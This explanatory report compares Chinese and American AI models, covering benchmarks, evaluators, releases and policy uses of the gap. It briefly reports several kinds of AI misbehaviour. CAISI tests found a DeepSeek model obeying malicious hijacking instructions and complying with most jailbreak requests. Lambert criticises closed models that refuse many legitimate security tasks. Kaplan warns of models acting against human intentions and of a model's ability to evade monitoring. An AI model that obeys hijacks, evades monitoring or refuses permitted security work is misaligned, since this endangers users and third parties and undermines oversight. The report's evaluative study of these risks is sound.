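# Comparing Chinese and American AI Models: Benchmarks and the Monitoring of Relative Performance

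## Models, tests and the bodies that compare them

Comparisons of Chinese and American AI models estimate how far one country's best systems trail the other's. Governments, universities, companies and individual analysts publish them, usually by comparing models' scores on the same tests, and express the gap as a difference in scores or a delay in months. In 2026 the results disagreed widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the American lead at 2.7 per cent as of March. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, put it at about eight months in May. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), put it at four to five months in July, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)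 reported that developers in a blind test preferred a Chinese model to every leading American one for front-end coding, which produces the part of a website that visitors see. These comparisons covered different models and tasks and used different units, so several of the figures can be right at once.

### Models, releases and weights

The systems compared here are large language models, programs that read text (and often images) and write text in reply. A model's abilities are encoded in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. The model is first trained to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, and later to answer questions and solve problems well. The largest models have trillions of parameters. Developers release new versions every few months, and many versions let the user choose how long the model reasons before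 it answers. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) tried one Chinese model at its low, medium and max settings. A score applies to one version at one setting, but headlines about "Kimi" or "Claude" often leave out both.

Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Chinese announcements usually call such a model "open source", though People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. Testers can run these models without going through the developer. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. To test a closed model, testers send questions to the developer's service, normally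 through a programming interface (API), and score the responses.

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but not all open-weight models are Chinese, and not all Chinese models are open. OpenAI has an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship closed, as Stan (2026) reported in November in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. In March 2026, the best open-weight model on the leaderboard Stanford used was GLM-5, at 1,454 points, while the best Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464. Treating the 49-point gap between open and closed models as the gap between the two countries would therefore have overstated the latter by ten points.

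A model is released when people outside the company can use it, and this often happens in stages. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April and the final version in August. The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had access from 24 February, according to scaling01. Anyone measuring the lag between Chinese and American models in months has to choose which of these dates to use.

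### Benchmarks, agents and tokens

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The simplest kind works like a school exam. OTIS-AIME 2025, one of the sets CAISI uses, has 30 advanced high-school mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers between 0 and 999, so a computer can mark them. GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that need graduate-level knowledge.

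Other benchmarks give the model a practical task. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model gets a real software project and a description of a fault to repair. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and the score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. No model can do this work in one reply, so the tester runs the model as an agent. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or runs out of budget. CAISI runs most of its agent tests with a standard scaffold, the ReAct agent in the testing toolkit Inspect.

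The budget is a number of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, each a short word or part of a longer one. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) equates a million tokens with roughly 1,500 A4 pages. CAISI allows a weighted total of one million tokens per task on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. Developers also charge by the token, so the token count measures both effort and cost.

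The gap between Chinese and American models varies widely with the kind of test. In CAISI's spring results, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on OTIS-AIME, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench it scored 44 per cent, against 78 for GPT-5.5.

### The developers

Four American companies appear in nearly every comparison: OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) regards the frontier as largely a contest among the first three. Arena's March ranking, however, placed xAI second, eight points behind Anthropic.

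China has more developers, and their origins are more varied. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, was founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019 as Zhipu AI and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Seed models. The field also includes Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, Xiaomi and many others. Gul's most unusual example is Meituan, a food-delivery company that entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

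The lead among Chinese developers changes often. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. DeepSeek had taken the lead by April 2026, Z.ai overtook it on CAISI's tests in June, and Moonshot had the strongest Chinese model again in July. An evaluator who kept testing DeepSeek because of its fame would have missed the strongest Chinese model for most of the year.

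### The evaluators

Two of the bodies that publish comparisons belong to governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, publishes reports comparing individual Chinese models with American ones. The first series covered DeepSeek and was critical, as NIST's headline, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, indicates. The reports assess ability, security and safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests), and some also cover cost or censorship. They describe their methods in unusual detail, which matters because an American agency is evaluating its country's rivals.

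The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also a government body, focuses on dangerous capabilities such as hacking. It has worked with CAISI on a Chinese model. According to NDTV (2026), it has also published its own estimate that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025.

Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that collects benchmark results, runs some tests itself and combines the scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Artificial Analysis, a company, publishes the Intelligence Index, the figure that news reports quote most, alongside data on speed and price. The version of the index current in October combined ten tests. Vals AI, another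 company, tests models on professional work with benchmarks including TaxEval, CorpFin and CaseLaw. The AI Index reports on these benchmarks and finds that the gap between the top 15 models on tests of this sort can be as small as three percentage points.

Unlike all of these, Arena rates models by users' votes. Visitors to its site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated model wins about 64 per cent of the votes between the two. There is no answer key, so the ratings measure what users prefer.

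The AI Index is an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It mostly gathers other people's measurements, and its figure for the American lead comes directly from Arena's leaderboard, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, has also published percentages, and several Chinese institutes run their own test suites, many of them in Chinese.

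### Releases from 2023 to December 2026

In 2023, American models were clearly ahead of Chinese ones. Stanford's chart for that spring compares OpenAI's GPT-4 with ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese model with about six billion parameters, and The Next Web (2026) cites American leads of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on the major benchmarks of the time.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as on a par with OpenAI's o1. Arena's voters rated the two almost equally in February, with R1 at 1,400 points and o1 at 1,405. The release also set off a fall of more than a trillion dollars in the value of American technology shares, which is why every Chinese model since is still compared with R1.

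| Model | Developer | First public access | Weights available |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | same day |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | same day |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 (preview) | April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | same day |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
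| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | November 2026 | closed |

Fifteen months later, DeepSeek V4 Pro caused much less of a stir. DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) pointed out. CAISI judged it more harshly, rating it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. GLM-5.2 followed in June, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI rated it level overall with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but on hacking tasks it matched the newer Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

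Kimi K3 revived talk of parity between Chinese and American models. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model to date, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a less favorable result. In a test that required 32 steps to break into a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 also scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on Epoch's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

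In August the developers began to change their release habits. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and in November Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max at all. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the strongest independent results of any Chinese model so far. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as K3 with further training. Willison noted that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its first day. That was three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two above Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It did less well in Arena's ranking of agents, which draws on more than 17,500 working sessions with real users. It came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, according to the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) in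 *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜*.

The near-tie on the Intelligence Index lasted only weeks. By mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and these are now the two leading American models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), from 4 December, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, with a score of 46 to 47. Its score in October was 55. A fall of that size for an unchanged model suggests that the index changed in between, so the October and December scores are not directly comparable.

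The newest Chinese release is MiniMax's M4, launched on 6 December. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that at the launch the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100, blamed a shortage of computing power and promised a stronger version soon.

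## Why governments track the gap and which decisions depend on it

Governments usually ask how far Chinese models trail American ones because they have a decision to make, and that decision determines what they should measure. Officials who set chip export controls need to know whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Those buying software for a ministry care more about whether an attacker can trick the model into leaking passwords. In practice, officials and commentators often apply one headline figure to every question.

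### Official mandates in the United States

The main American mandate is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Its opening sentence, reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025) by the think tank CNAS, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan sets priorities for the executive branch and is not a statute. The text in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) consists largely of recommendations for federal agencies, including several that involve evaluating foreign AI.

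| Task | Bodies responsible |
|---|---|
| Study Chinese frontier models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results as appropriate | CAISI |
| Regularly update assessments of how widely the national security establishments of the US, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools | Department of Defense, with the Director of National Intelligence |
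| Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security | Intelligence agencies, Department of Energy, CAISI, National Security Council, White House science office |
| Evaluate national security risks from AI | CAISI, security agencies, research institutions |

According to the law firm Steptoe, the security evaluations may cover subjects including biosecurity, weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the use of foreign AI systems inside the United States. The Plan also directs CAISI to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. This is the closest the Plan comes to an instruction to measure the gap, and it doesn't specify a method or unit. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is one way to carry out that assessment.

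In its charter for a January hearing, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) asked what legislation should complement the Plan. The witness was Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office.

### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts at the time put American technology at least three years ahead. Chow wrote that by July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Alibaba owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models at Ai2, estimated the lead at three to five months in his newsletter, Interconnects. By both estimates, the lead shrank while the chip controls were in force.

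To judge whether the controls work, officials need to know both the trend and its cause, because different causes call for different policies. Chinese developers may be getting the chips anyway. Lambert had heard that they obtain meaningful amounts of computing power by skirting the controls, which would support stricter enforcement, one of the aims listed on the official web page for the *AI Action Plan*. They may also be using their chips more efficiently. Moonshot reported that K3 converts computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW, in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), that the chip curbs had pushed Chinese developers to be "more creative and efficient". If he is right, tighter controls could lead to further gains in efficiency.

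Another explanation, from Lambert, is that catching up costs less than finding the next advance. If so, the lag could fall to a few months and stay there. Distillation, where it happens, would also shorten the lag without new chips.

A falling lag is consistent with all of these and does not show how large the lag would have been without controls. An evaluator advising on chips should therefore publish estimates of training compute alongside the scores, even though, as Lambert admits, outsiders have very limited measurements of it. If progress speeds up, the trailing country can also fall further behind in ability while the lag in months stays the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If progress doubles in speed, a five-month lag covers as much improvement as a ten-month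 lag did before.

### Restrictions on Chinese developers and government purchasing

Bans and purchasing rules depend mainly on the risks a model poses to its users. A model eight months behind the frontier may be good enough for a tax office's paperwork but unsafe to connect to the office's email.

According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions in simulations, for example by sending phishing emails or leaking login details. When testers used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards), it complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models often repeated misleading narratives favoured by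 the Chinese Communist Party.

These results matter to different people. An agency that gives a model access to its files should worry most about hijacking. Jailbreaks mainly endanger third parties, since it is the user who attempts the misuse, and a rule against government purchases would do little about them. Political slant matters most where a model informs the public. The Action Plan addresses it through CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models and through purchasing guidelines that would require any developer selling large language models to the government to keep its systems free of "top-down ideological bias".

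The risks also depend on how an agency runs the model. If it uses a Chinese developer's own service, its data goes to that developer. Running an open-weight model on the agency's own computers avoids this, but the model can still be hijacked or give slanted answers. According to an Axios report that Lambert quotes in Interconnects, the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

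The gap in ability is relevant to these decisions because it helps to show what a ban would cost American businesses. Graylin told DW that for 98 per cent of customers, a difference of one or two per cent is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more for. If he is right, American businesses lose more from a ban when the gap is narrow.

### Cyber defence

Network defenders need a forecast of when anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the interval until then "preparation time". During it, defenders with access to the closed models can find and fix weaknesses first. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI has adopted a similar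 term, "defenders window", from its president, Greg Brockman.

Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Applying AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months to that date gives a range of early August to early November. However, AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump, and Kimi K3 still fell well short of the best American models in July. Defenders should plan to be ready by early August, since finishing too early does much less harm than finishing too late.

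This preparation time is the interval between closed models and open ones, whichever country they come from. If an American company published the weights of its best model tomorrow, preparation time would fall to zero, but the gap between the countries would not change. Conversely, Qwen4-Max was a stronger Chinese model, but Alibaba kept it closed, so attackers got nothing new to download. Delaying the release of weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, directly lengthens preparation time.

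### Military planning

Officials in Washington regard the lead in frontier AI as critical partly because, as DW puts it, whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily. But public test scores are a weak guide to military strength, because an army that has put a modest model into every headquarters may gain more from AI than one whose better model is still waiting for security approval. The Action Plan therefore asks the Department of Defense for a comparison of AI adoption.

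Planners also need to know about systems that outsiders cannot test. A public comparison made during the six weeks when only Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview would have understated the American frontier. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. Benchmarks of released models cannot measure these systems, so planners need the intelligence on foreign projects that the Plan calls for collecting.

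### Kimi K3 and the arguments for opposite policies

After Kimi K3 launched in July 2026, people drew opposite conclusions from the same gap. Lambert thought it had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Within a week of the launch, DW reported, President Trump had threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. Supporters of tighter restrictions argue that Chinese developers narrowed the gap partly by distilling American models on an industrial scale, so open access rewards copying. They also argue that a lead with military and economic value needs more protection as it shrinks.

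The US government was considering such measures even in 2025, when the gap was wider. According to the Axios report, the Commerce Department that year weighed adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have barred them from obtaining American technology without a licence. It also circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open-source models, and two other offices considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using them.

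Lambert used the shorter lag to argue against heavy restrictions. He does not believe that a government can effectively ban a digital product, especially for people with bad intentions. He argues that a ban at home would leave Americans using closed models that refuse many security tasks, while attackers elsewhere probed American defences with capable Chinese models. A ban would also slow research and the spread of useful applications. He worries more broadly about complacency. He writes in Interconnects that open models will eventually cross every important threshold and that a delay of three, six or nine months is short, so governments should use the time to prepare society and build their own capacity to evaluate models.

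He accepts part of the opposing case. He calls it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. He thinks publishing the weights of a model more capable than any other, as Mythos was when Anthropic announced it, would carry serious risks. He also wants American companies to keep making the best models.

The dispute is therefore about whether restrictions can lengthen the lag and who would be harmed by the attempt. Evidence on how Chinese developers responded to earlier restrictions would help more than a more precise estimate of the current lag, which would settle neither question.

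The same disagreement has an economic version. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", and Lambert agrees that strong open models reduce the closed companies' profits and so their investment in future models. People who want the fastest possible American progress will therefore worry about a narrow gap. Lambert welcomes this effect because it gives society more time and spreads control over AI more widely.

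In China, official statements after K3 put more weight on openness and adoption. Beijing dismissed the theft accusations as baseless and called the threatened bans "technological bullying". The same month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI and to spreading it around the world. Lambert reads this as an industrial strategy in which China builds up users first and profits later, as it did with cars and solar panels. A government with that aim benefits from comparisons showing that a downloadable model is cheap enough and close enough to the best closed models to be worth adopting. The high rankings and narrow gaps reported by the state press fit this reading. DeepSeek and MiniMax have been more modest about their own models, though MiniMax's founder's complaint about a shortage of computing power also supports the case for more chips.

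### Talks on limits to AI

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by joint standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including on how to verify that each side complies. He argued that coordinated pacing could work without the United States losing its lead. Leavy (2026) argued the opposite in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

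The size of the American lead matters to any decision to slow AI development, because each month of delay shortens the lead by a month if Chinese developers carry on as before. Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". None of the 2026 estimates gives the United States a lead that long, so a delay on that scale would use it up unless China slowed as well. Chinese developers might slow anyway as they ran out of American advances to follow, but nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on following. This helps explain why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, paired "holding the line on export controls" with coordination with China.

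Political signals on cooperation with China have been mixed. Around Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a US-Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In early October, however, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026) reported that the president had turned down broader cooperation and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

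Any agreed limit would need a quantity that both sides could measure. OpenAI called for common measurements in September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, and on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Capability would be measured by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Their post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

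Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training.

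Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, Kaplan argued that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model. Third, he argued that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where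 he sees a greater risk of models acting against human intentions.

The first of these drawbacks would also distort a comparison between countries, since it hides the work of any developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would be good but less good than other proposals. They point out that a developer could cheat by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be within the limit.

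The published loss figures also can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A US-Chinese agreement would need a common text that neither side had trained on and a unit that did not depend on how each model splits text into tokens. Inspectors could run this test themselves on a Chinese model if its developer published the weights from the end of pretraining, but for closed American models they would need the company's cooperation. Rival governments would also be more concerned than companies about what disclosure reveals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors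 "a clearer picture of where we stand".

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators already estimate overall ability for both countries' models, so existing comparisons could provide some of the measurements an agreement would need. Measuring the other two depends much more on access to the developers.

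### The race objection

Some critics think that publishing the gap does harm because it turns AI into a contest with a score. Both sides can treat any result as a reason to speed up, since the leader may fear losing a narrow lead and the side behind may rush to close a wide one. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it means to lead, "on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long", and how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. The Action Plan's opening sentence suggests that the race mentality he describes is real.

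Government testing does not seem to have prompted the reaction to K3, though. The threats came within a week of the launch, when Moonshot's claims and the early leaderboards were already in the news and the first government test results were only just appearing. K3 did worse in those tests than the headlines suggested. Without independent testing, officials would still have had estimates of the gap to react to, but those estimates would have come from companies with something to sell. Any agreement to slow down AI development would also require each side to know roughly how capable the other's models were.

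The objection applies more strongly to how evaluators publish their results. People can easily treat a single national score as the result of a race. An estimate of when defenders will face a certain kind of attack is harder to treat that way, and defenders can act on it whichever country is ahead.

### Model scores and national strength

Bauschard also complains that the debate treats model capabilities as decisive while manufacturing, energy, engineering talent, alliances and deployment "fade into the background". The Action Plan supports him on deployment. It states that the bottleneck in the United States is slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the availability of models. DW puts China ahead on deployment and price.

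How much a country can do with its best model depends on its computing power. Moonshot's K3 was near the frontier, but demand after its launch was so high that the company had to pause new subscriptions. Lambert notes that Chinese developers have had fewer users to serve, which left more of their chips free for training. Their scores may therefore have made China's overall position look stronger than it was. As usage grows, the same chips will have to both train models and serve users.

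One reply is that AI may come to outweigh the other factors. Amodei believes models now speed up the building of their successors, in which case a small lead could grow quickly. Bauschard answers that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh everything else, there would be little reason to assume the United States would still control it. Neither argument can be tested with current scores.

The objection that benchmarks are only a proxy is a good reason not to treat a benchmark gap as a ranking of national power. It applies much less to cyber defence, because an attacker who downloads a Chinese model needs only enough hardware to run it, not access to China's factories or power stations.

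## Deciding what a comparison should measure

No single test can inform decisions as different as export controls, purchasing and cyber defence. A comprehensive comparison would cover at least the eleven domains below. Evaluators have tested models from both countries in all eleven, but some domains have much better tests than others. There are several good tests for cyber operations, while military judgement has a few research benchmarks, none of which includes a Chinese model released since April 2026.

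| Domain | Tests taken by models from both countries | Do they separate the leading models? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME, SMT, PUMaC, FrontierMath | School-level tests no longer do; FrontierMath did in July |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond, FrontierScience | By a few points |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench | PortBench clearly, SWE-Bench Verified less so |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Clearly |
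| Cyber operations | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond, AISI's tasks and simulated networks | Clearly |
| Long tasks done by agents | AISI's simulated networks, Arena's agent ranking | Yes, but there are few such tests |
| Professional work | TaxEval, CorpFin, CaseLaw | Often by only a few points |
| Military and foreign-policy judgement | Research benchmarks on older models | Much of it has no agreed right answer |
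| Safeguards | CAISI's sets of harmful requests | Yes, but the form of the request matters |
| Resistance to hijacking | CAISI's HijackEval | Yes |
| Political slant | CAISI's and Vals AI's question sets | Partly; language and setting change the result |

Safeguards, resistance to hijacking and political slant differ from the other measures because they concern how a model behaves, not how much it can do. A developer can change them in either direction without making the model more capable, so expressing a difference in them as a lag in months makes little sense. CAISI leaves them out of its estimate of overall capability and reports them separately.

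### Two models on nine tests

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks in five domains. The scores below are percentages.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
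| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |

In mathematics, DeepSeek was almost level with GPT-5.5 and beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three tests. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples. The widest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult security exercises, though DeepSeek's score there is an estimate from a subset. Averaging the gaps within each domain and then across the five domains gives an average gap of 20 points. Without cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, it falls to about nine.

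The mathematics gap is small largely because of saturation, which occurs when the leading models all score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so GPT-5.5's three-point lead amounts to about one problem.

Percentages also compress differences near the top of the scale. Suppose that all the tasks on a test are equally hard and that one model's odds of solving each task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are ten times another's. If the weaker model solves 44 per cent of the tasks, its odds are 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79. The stronger model's odds are then 7.9, so it solves 89 per cent, a lead of 45 points. But if the weaker model solves 97 per cent, its odds are about 32 and the stronger model solves 99.7 per cent, so the same difference in ability produces a lead of less than three points.

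OTIS-AIME became saturated quickly. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, scores on the test ranged from 58 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 92 for GPT-5. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 the following July, all five models scored between 97 and 100. On SMT, GLM-5.2 scored 98 and Claude Mythos Preview 95, a difference smaller than the margin of error on Mythos Preview's score. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview 80. CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. On a saturated test, the wording of the prompt can therefore affect scores more than the model's country of origin does.

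None of this is a problem for a buyer whose work is no harder than the test. A tutoring company that wants help with high-school mathematics can conclude from these scores that either country's model is good enough. But the same scores are not evidence about research mathematics or ability in general.

Two tests in one domain can disagree almost as much as tests in different domains. In software, DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-Bench Verified but by 34 on PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can repair faults in existing projects, while PortBench tests whether it can rewrite whole programs in another language. PortBench is also private, so developers cannot prepare for it. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

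An evaluator who looks at the results first can therefore find a set of tests to support almost any conclusion. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models about two months old. CAISI committed to its list before it had the results, so it could not choose tests to fit a conclusion. The list still isn't neutral, because it gives cybersecurity a fifth of the weight. That is reasonable for a security agency but would be odd for a hospital that wants help with patients' letters.

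### Science, professional work and long tasks

The science benchmarks mostly test whether a model can answer hard questions. GPQA-Diamond is close to saturated, and GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by only five points on FrontierScience. CAISI's July results on FrontierScience come from the benchmark's olympiad problems, which have short answers that a computer can mark. Research also involves choosing a question, designing an experiment and noticing when a result is wrong, and neither benchmark covers much of that.

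Biology deserves separate treatment, because some knowledge used to develop vaccines could also help someone cause an outbreak. According to the Chinese summary in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the CNAS report *Red Lines* (2026) cites a practical virology test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent, against a human average of 22.6 per cent. The test compares R1 with people, so the result supports a warning about the model but does not measure a gap between the countries, and R1 is also nearly two years old.

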